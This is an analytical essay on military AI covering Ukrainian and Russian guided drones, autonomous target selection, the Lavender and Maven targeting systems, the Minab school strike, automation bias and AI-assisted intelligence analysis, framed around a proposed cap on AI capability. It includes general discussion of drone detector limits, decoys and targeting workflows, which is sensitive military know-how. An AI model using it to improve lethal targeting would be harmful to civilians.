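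Aguirre's looser cap on running speed would not affect these drones either. At 30 pictures a second, the largest version uses about 7.7 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so reaching his cap would take the pooled computing of some 13 million drones.

Ukrainian engineers prefer small models. These run on cheap chips, and CSIS reports that they analyse drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model when each handles one kind of material. Well-labelled pictures seem to be scarcer than computation. Avengers, a team at Ukraine's defence ministry, has built a large labelled collection, and approved companies can train their own models on parts of it. The team also keeps a separate test set, in which the same tank may appear in different colours, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. The low demands on computation help explain how Russia could build autonomous weapons while lagging in the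 AI race, the puzzle that motivates *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026).

### How many, how accurate and how expensive

Drones with automatic guidance were rare in 2024, when Ukraine ordered 10,000 of them and built nearly 2 million drones in all. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the army wanted them to make up at least half of its purchases in 2025, but the army probably fell well short of that. NORDA Dynamics had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog guidance modules by the end of that year. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) puts total output in 2025 at nearly 5 million drones, without naming a source. If that figure is right, NORDA could have equipped about 1% of them. Other firms also sold modules, but The New York Times found at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most wounds.

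Use seems to have grown quickly since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance became widespread on FPV drones from 2025 and on middle-strike drones from 2026. Middle-strike drones are small aircraft that reach some 150 miles behind the front, and in spring 2026 they began to hit Russian supply convoys relentlessly. Ukraine makes only tens of thousands of them a year, compared with millions of FPV drones, so they could matter a great deal even as a tiny share of the total.

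The claims about accuracy are harder to judge. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold gain, which is right only if the starting rate is close to 20%. These figures come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a count of launches and hits. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, reports a hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee, citing The New York Times.

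The gain also depends on who would otherwise fly the drone. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for manually controlled drones in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Compared with pilots that good, guidance would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Technicians who work with AI-guided weapons told The New York Times that these tend to be less accurate than weapons controlled by skilled humans. Both accounts could be right if guidance helps beginners and pilots who face jamming much more than it helps experts with a clear signal.

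Manufacturers also report different capabilities, but for different products. One who had tested machine vision for almost two years told a reporter in May 2025 that it was still "raw". The Institute for the Study of War reports that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. In summer 2025, NORDA Dynamics gave the range of its pixel lock as 2,000 metres. That system locks onto a target the pilot has already identified, which is easier than recognising one.

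If the three- to fourfold gain is right, an army that fitted guidance to half its drones would get 2 to 2.5 times as many hits from the same number of drones. The extra cost is small. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs about $50 to $100. The Hornet, a larger AI-guided drone from another Schmidt company, costs less than €5,000, according to an unnamed source quoted by the German newspaper BILD and cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics*.

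### Drones that chose their own targets

The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target dates from 6 July 2026, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators had sent the drone, a Molniya, towards a petrol station. It exploded nearby and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian specialists think it was programmed to find the propane tanks by itself and failed to get round a building on the way. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of recovered hardware showed its Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that costs several hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives this account, based on an investigation by The New York Times.

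Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of that investigation, explains why the specialists think nobody was steering. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six was not transmitting any radio signals. That is good evidence that no pilot was controlling them at the end of the flight, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not transmit either. The computer's unencrypted memory is better evidence of target selection. Ukrainian officials say it held pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the program had learned to attack.

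Nvidia confirmed the hardware but not the software. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The analysis also comes from one side in the war. Bondar nevertheless called the attack the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. According to the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station and the drone chose which part of it to hit. The drone probably meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but it had much less choice than one sent to search a whole district.

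Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 without any link to an operator. He said people who later flew drones over the site found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, calls his statement the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers. According to the article, Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets.

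The Russian and Ukrainian armies are still experimenting with AI that selects targets. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in mid-2025 Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six, that selected targets without an operator's approval. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets in Crimea. But Meduza wrote that armies had so far used machine vision on a large scale only to follow a target that an operator had already chosen. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news outlet UNN, also concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

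### Which failures would more intelligence cure?

Some failures happen because a program loses its target or confuses it with something else. The Institute for the Study of War reports that footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris at the last moment. A better tracker might have stayed on the vehicle. A system with an ordinary person's knowledge of the world would also be able to rule out the debris, since vehicles do not turn into rubble. More capable AI would help prevent such failures, and developers could make much of that improvement while staying far below human level.

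Detectors also tend to get much worse when conditions differ from those in training. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An army that tests its weapons in only one kind of terrain may unknowingly tune them to it and make them worse elsewhere. Such errors are hard to detect because nobody can fully explain why a network gave a particular label.

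Human-level judgement would probably solve much of this problem, since a soldier who has learned to recognise tanks in a forest will recognise one on sand. Retraining on new data also solves much of it, and Ukrainian engineers do this often. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone, according to CSIS. Retraining only works once somebody has collected examples, so it helps little in the first days of a war in a new place.

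Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns. CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition, but also reports that AI can spot some that fool people. The advantage presumably shifts as each side adapts. A more capable AI would help when the clue is in the surroundings, for example if a tank sits in a muddy field with no tracks leading to it. If the decoy looks real in every way the camera can record, a better sensor would help more, such as a heat camera that can show whether a vehicle has run its engine recently.

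Sometimes the picture holds too little information to identify a target. A cheap camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide covers about 1.6 metres per pixel at 500 metres. A tank seen from the side is then four or five pixels long, and no AI, however capable, could reliably tell it from a tractor. Fog, rain and darkness make this worse.

Drones that run the same program can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a detector mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in 1% of scenes. If 100 drones with unrelated programs of that quality each see a bus, on average one will attack it. If all 100 run the same program and see the same bus in the same light, none will attack in 99 scenes out of 100, and all will attack in the other. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a trial with a few scenes would probably miss the problem. A more capable program would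 make the mistake less often, though its copies would still make it together. Using different programs would make it less likely that all the drones attack at once, and a person who had to approve the first strike might prevent the attack.

Cooperation between drones can go wrong too. A group that keeps attacking until its software registers the target as destroyed might use up all its munitions on a decoy that never burns.

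A better drone would not necessarily have saved the people in Zaporizhzhia. If it had steered round the building, it might have hit propane tanks at a petrol station and caused a larger explosion. A system with an expert's judgement might have detected civilians and called off the attack, but only if its makers had designed it to do so.

### What a ceiling could still affect

A ceiling on AI capability would matter more for planning drone attacks than for the drones themselves. Designers have not yet built autonomous weapons that can stay in the air for long and pursue many kinds of target in order of importance, and a Ukrainian captain told The New York Times that this would take a great deal of money and time. A general-purpose model could perhaps provide some of these abilities. Given an order such as "stop supplies crossing the river tonight", it might plan routes, targets and timings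 for 200 drones, then revise the plan as it lost some of them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a system from the US company Scale AI for command, targeting and report writing, as demonstrated by 2024. They list Hivemind, software from the US company Shield AI that can coordinate swarms, as already in use.

How much ability such planning needs is uncertain. Ordinary software has long handled routes and timings, and existing general-purpose models may already interpret a commander's order well enough. Since the MIRI draft would let armies keep those models, a ceiling would remove only the advantage of stronger ones. That advantage could be large if planning far beyond human ability helps win swarm battles, but it would be small if the outcome depends mostly on jamming and on who has more drones.

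Stronger general-purpose models could also write better guidance software, label pictures faster and invent ways to fool an enemy's detectors. A capability ceiling would limit this, but models below it could still help a good deal.

Drones would be hard to limit through chip controls because the computers they use are small and widely available. Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia but says it cannot track each one through resellers. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile in August 2026, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began.

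The strongest models also run on racks of chips that do not fit on a small drone. A drone could use one in flight only by radio, and jamming would often cut the link. An army with a very capable AI planner would therefore do most of the planning before launch, and each drone would carry out its part with a small detector and a tracker.

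## How does AI choose targets, and where do the errors come from?

The detector in a drone works on the camera image in the last seconds before impact. Targeting software is used earlier, in a headquarters, to help decide which buildings and people an army will attack. A missile with perfect guidance will still destroy a school if the target list lists the building as a naval depot. The two best-reported cases of targeting software are Israel's systems in Gaza and the American Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. Nothing in the reporting on either suggests that the AI has better judgement than a human expert.

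### From sensor to strike

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy's anti-ship missiles. Satellites photograph the coast, drones film the roads, and listening stations record radio and telephone traffic. Software then fuses these records by working out which ones concern the same place, such as a photograph of a lorry in a yard and a radio signal from that yard. A person or program nominates the yard as a target and gives its coordinates. Analysts check the nomination against recent pictures and a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools. Lawyers assess whether the yard is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Planners pick a weapon, a commander approves the strike, a crew launches it, and analysts study the damage.

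The Pentagon's main targeting software is Maven, supplied by the US company Palantir. It lets staff plan a strike in one program by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In the Iran campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and AI tools evaluated the strikes afterwards (Washington Post (2026), *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*). Senior officials said Maven also helped choose weapons (Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, search and summarise documents for it.

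| Step | What AI did in US operations in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Little that officials have described | Directed satellites, drones and listening stations |
| Fusing it | Combined the feeds and summarised documents | Interpreted the result |
| Nominating a target | Suggested sites, coordinates and priorities | Nominated sites too, many of them years earlier |
| Checking it | Could compare old and new satellite pictures if a reviewer asked | Legal review and vetting by analysts |
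| Choosing a weapon | Recommended munitions | Made the choice |
| Approving | Nothing, officially | Usually a three-star commander |
| Striking | Not part of Maven's reported work | Launched the weapon |
| Assessing the damage | Made an evaluation | Analysts studied pictures and other intelligence |

Planners select many targets long before a war. These are called deliberate targets, and they are typically fixed sites. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has compiled lists of them for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database in which each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. According to Albergotti, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and much less to recheck known sites. A site can therefore change without anyone updating its entry.

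### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known systems in Gaza select different kinds of target. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and facilities, while Lavender marks people. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises an earlier report in which a former intelligence officer described the Gospel as "a mass assassination factory". Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

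According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on data about people it already regarded as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program then looked for similar features among the other residents of Gaza, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a suspect. Lowering that cut-off makes the list longer and usually raises the share of mistakes on it. The officers described constant pressure to produce more targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 people.

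A system like this needs very little computation. The army has not published Lavender's design, but if it weighed 1,000 features for each of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, scoring everyone once would take about 5 × 10^9 FLOP. Training on all of them 1,000 times would take about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP. The MIRI draft would start monitoring at about 700 million times the computation used for that training. Turning intercepted calls into features would take more computation, but existing models can do it.

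The reported error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when officers examined several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to one of the armed groups. The army then let officers adopt the list without thoroughly examining why the program had marked each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

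If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check would catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The 90% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One of the magazine's sources said that the training data had included civil defence workers, and a checker using the same loose definition would have counted a marked rescue worker as a correct identification.

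A more accurate list might have saved fewer lives than these figures suggest. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to a family. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Suppose an army bombs the homes of 1,000 people from a list that is 90% accurate, and each bomb kills five bystanders. The bombs kill 5,100 civilians, including the 100 people wrongly listed. With a perfect list of 1,000 militants, they would still kill 5,000. Dropping the 100 wrong names without replacing them would save 600 people. In this example, the rule about acceptable deaths, which commanders wrote, matters far more than the accuracy of the classifier.

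The Israeli army denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. Part of the disagreement may be over wording, since a program that scores people could feed a database that analysts consult. The dispute over how long analysts spent on each target is factual, and the army has not released records that would settle it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the organisation has documented Israel's automated tools in Gaza, only some of which use AI, and assessed their risks to civilians.

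### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, which had Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. By 11 March American forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

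In the first hours of the campaign, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures that The New York Times (2026) examined show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Later pictures show three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the DIA's entry still labelled the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used that entry to create the coordinates, according to the preliminary finding of the US military's own inquiry.

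The military had several chances to notice that the site had changed. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database (The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times). Before the war, databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. Reviewers would normally have looked over the target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new pictures pixel by pixel. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked.

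### What investigators have established about AI's part

People who know the preliminary findings mostly blame human error. The military's investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake, and officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

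Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The two accounts are compatible. Maven could have taken an old entry with a wrong label, given it a high priority and shown it to an officer among a thousand other targets. The original mistake would then be human, and the software would have made it look more urgent. The public evidence does not show whether this happened, who approved the strike or whether any reviewer looked at a recent picture. Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports that it suggests targets, while The New York Times writes that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

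The inquiry has moved slowly. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted a first draft of the report in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was complex and nearly finished (Stewart and Zengerle (2026)). By early July the Pentagon had still not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts re-examine all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance, though a US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The report was still unpublished in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said then that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was only his opinion.

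Congress has not established what Maven did at Minab. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from two human rights organisations, two research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon, so none could speak for the people who had run the targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has helped to make. Those warnings were about such systems in general. In a report dated 14 September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime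 of an indiscriminate attack. That finding concerns the attack as a whole and does not depend on which program or person made the mistake.

The military has continued to shorten the early steps of targeting. Tucker (2026), in the June article *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves instead of answering one question at a time. Tucker adds that concerns persist about how much power such agents have and who governs them. If the tool works as intended, a commander could have a new list of options within seconds, but checking a building would take about as long as it did before.

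### A thousand nominations a day

A more accurate targeting system can produce as many errors as before if the army uses it to nominate targets faster. The precision of a targeting system is the share of its nominations that are correct. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets a day at 90% precision, so 100 are wrong. If engineers raise the precision to 95% and the army then nominates 2,000 targets a day, 100 are still wrong.

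The reviewers now have less time for each nomination. Ten people reviewing for eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them, which is 4.8 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations but only 2.4 minutes for each of 2,000. If N is the number of nominations, p the precision and c the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, then the number of wrong strikes is N × (1 − p) × (1 − c). The table assumes that every 4.8 minutes of review halves the chance that a mistake survives, which is a reasonable guess, and that reviewers never reject a correct target.

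| System | Nominations a day | Wrong nominations | Review time for each | Share of mistakes caught | Wrong strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% precision | 1,000 | 100 | 4.8 minutes | 50% | 50 |
| 95%, same tempo | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8 minutes | 50% | 25 |
| 95%, double tempo | 2,000 | 100 | 2.4 minutes | 29% | 71 |
| 95%, ten times the tempo | 10,000 | 500 | 29 seconds | 7% | 467 |

At the old tempo, the better system causes half as many wrong strikes as the worse one. At double the tempo, it causes about 40% more than the worse one did at the old tempo. To break even, it would need a precision of about 96.5% at double the tempo and about 99.5% at ten times the tempo. The last row allows slightly more time per nomination than the officer in Gaza described.

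But the result depends on whether the army runs out of targets. If the enemy has a fixed 10,000 sites worth attacking, an army using the old system attacks them all in ten days with 500 wrong strikes, and one using the better system at double tempo takes five days with about 350. The faster army makes fewer mistakes in total, although it makes more each day. It does worse only if it uses the extra capacity to attack targets it would otherwise have left alone. This seems to have happened to some extent in both wars. Lavender's list included low-ranking militants, and the United States added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack on Iran.

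Outdated data causes errors that neither more review time nor a better model can remove. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong nominations come from database entries that were correct when they were written. A model that sees only the database will nominate those 20 however well it reasons, so its precision cannot rise above 98%. Reviewers who check the same database will find an entry that confirms the nomination, whether they spend 20 seconds or an hour. Catching the error requires a new image of the site or a source that does not draw on the database. Getting either depends more on permission and a working link between systems than on how capable the model is.

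### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The calculation assumes that reviewers judge independently and only need time. In practice they know what the machine has recommended, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may lower the share of mistakes they catch. An interviewee discussing Gaza in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, raised the concern that people who approve targets may only be rubber-stamping them and may not even be able to understand how the system reached its result.

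Experiments support the concern that people rely too much on automated aids. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999), students did simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who worked without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though their other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Trained targeting officers might do better than these students did in a laboratory.

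In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it a little, those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training could therefore help, though a short course might leave officers with just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much. The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

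Even reviewers who distrust the machine face another difficulty, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment that resembled baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a targeting system that is right 99% of the time have the same problem. An officer who has approved 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect that the next one will be a school. Improving a system can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its errors, an effect the example above leaves out because it keeps their skill constant.

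Combat offers fewer clean tests of this bias. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The crews had only moments to decide, so lack of time and excessive trust both probably played a part. To measure the bias in current targeting, researchers would need records of how often officers overruled Maven or Lavender and how often they were right to.

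### Would better models spare civilians?

One could conclude from these cases that stale data, a fast pace and thin review cause more harm than limited cognitive ability does. An analyst had understood the Minab site correctly in 2019, so the job did not require superhuman ability, but that knowledge never reached the people who chose the target. Similarly, in 1999 the CIA, working from old maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting strike killed three people.

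The claim fits Lavender less well. Some of Lavender's mistakes presumably came from the limits of what phone records can show about a person, but a more capable model might have prevented some of them. The strike in Kabul in August 2021 also counts against the claim. An American drone killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children (Just Security). The Americans misjudged what they saw rather than relying on an old file, and better judgement could have saved ten people. Nobody has published a count of mistaken strikes by cause, and the famous cases may not be typical. The claim is therefore plausible for fixed sites and much weaker for people and vehicles.

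Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike because software can review far more material than a team of analysts. A closer look at satellite pictures, or just an internet search, would have revealed the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that because such systems can flag old data and prompt a further check, failing to set them up that way may itself breach the duty to take precautions in attack. Both arguments seem right, but neither requires a model beyond human level. The models that armed forces could keep under the MIRI draft are well able to compare each target with a recent photograph and search for its address.

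Central Command seems to have drawn the same conclusion. By September 2026 it had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether this works is unknown. Finding out would require comparing mistaken strikes before and after the change, at a similar pace of operations.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has cut back on human checks. In 2025 it ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). An AI checker as good as those analysts could do much of their work and cover many more targets. But it could miss the same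 things as the system that nominates targets if both draw on the same database.

A large war would make careful review harder still. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that procedures designed for fighting insurgents would suit a war with China, which would be much faster and larger (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). Commanders in such a war would have more reason to let software check targets as well as nominate them, but little time to find out whether it was checking them properly.

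## What could an intelligence service do with very many expert-level analysts?

The targeting systems used in Gaza and Iran drew on intelligence that had already been collected and sorted. Much of what agencies collect is never sorted, because they have too few people to read, watch or translate it. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recorded two messages in Arabic. In one the speaker said the match was about to begin, and in the other that tomorrow was zero hour. Linguists translated them on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington.

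The backlog has probably grown since. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures and maps, said in an interview that data from space had increased substantially over 15 years while the number of people working on it had not. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem" (Defense One, 2026). He wants AI to sort much more of the material so that people see the most important items first.

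### What the models do

Suppose a service records 100,000 phone calls a day from a foreign port. A speech-recognition model transcribes them, and a language model translates the transcripts. The language model then scores each call on a fixed question, such as whether the speakers mention a warship leaving, and passes on the few hundred that score highest. To link the calls to other records, another model turns each transcript and record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for embeddings close to that of a call about a delayed tanker might find a shipping notice that shares no words with it. A language model then drafts a report that cites the records found.

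Detectors like those in drones mark ships and vehicles in satellite pictures, and other software compares each new picture with older ones of the same place. Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, told Congress that automated tools do about 30% of the agency's basic analytic work. NGA's part of Maven produces millions of detections for more than 30,000 users, and commands report that it has cut the time to find an object by up to 80%. Some NGA products now reach readers without human editing. Whitworth told Breaking Defense in 2025 that these are labeled as entirely machine-generated so that commanders and the president can judge the risk.

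Agencies that work mainly with text and speech are moving the same way. More than 7,000 NSA analysts had tried generative AI tools by July 2024 (Defense One, *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says*, 2024), and the agency plans a new centre for AI (DiMolfetta, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, 2026). The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Michael Ellis, its deputy director, said in a speech that AI "coworkers" would draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

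Less is public about services outside the United States. Britain's MI6 was using AI in 2024, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The best-documented foreign case is Israel's Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence service. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and text messages, so that officers could ask it questions about the people they were monitoring. It was unclear whether the army had begun to use the model.

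### Two billion words a day

Published speed tests of DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, show how much text a small system could read. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, with the best software, every eight H100 chips in a larger cluster took in 52,300 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word. The model ran up to 3.3 times slower on separate groups of 16 chips with simpler software. At that slowest speed, 16 chips take in about 31,700 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion a day.

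An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break gets through 120,000 words. The table compares that with 16 chips running around the clock. Only the first row describes 16 chips working alone; the figures in the other rows are scaled down from larger clusters.

| Test | Tokens a second per 16 chips | Words a day | Analysts needed to read as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 16 chips, simpler software | 31,700 | 2.1 billion | 17,000 |
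| DeepSeek's own public service | 64,400 | 4.2 billion | 35,000 |
| Larger cluster, best software | 104,600 | 6.8 billion | 56,000 |

At 2025 prices the 16 chips cost about $500,000, or some $30 for each of the 17,000 analysts, before electricity and staff. Under the MIRI draft, an agency could leave them undeclared and keep running DeepSeek-V3 on them. Weaker chips also do well at this work. Ant Group, a Chinese company, got 16,500 tokens a second from each server of H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits (LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025)). That is about a third of the speed of an H100 server on documents of the same length. By September 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported that newer chips were 3.8 times as fast as H100s, chip for chip.

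These speeds measure only how fast the model takes in text. Writing a 40-word note on each 1,500-word document would add about a tenth to the time, and 16 chips could still process more than a million documents a day. If the model instead wrote 1,500 words of reasoning about each document, the chips could process about 290,000 a day.

Finding connections between documents is much harder. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and at the slowest speed the 16 chips would need about 2,000 years to read every pair side by side. Embeddings narrow the search, but they can miss a connection between two texts that have nothing obvious in common. Human analysts have the same difficulty, but they often overcome it because they already suspect where to look.

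### How good is the judgement?

Intelligence services are often asked how likely an event is, and researchers can score the answers once the outcome is known. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests language models and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) on such questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

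In October 2025, on a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. A forecaster would get those scores by always putting about 72% and 68%, respectively, on the outcome that then occurred. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. A service may therefore already have access to forecasts about as good as those of the best people, at least on public questions with clear answers. Secret questions with little evidence could be harder for both people and models.

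Running many copies of an AI analyst on the same question improves the forecast only up to a limit, because the copies' errors are correlated. Suppose each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of n copies has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ρ is 0.5, the average of 10,000 copies is about as accurate as the average of two analysts whose errors are independent. Beyond the first few dozen, additional copies barely improve the answer to any one question, but they can be used to cover more questions.

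Combining forecasts from different models helps more than combining forecasts from copies of one model, because different models' errors overlap less. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) compared the median forecast of twelve models with that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. With so few questions, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

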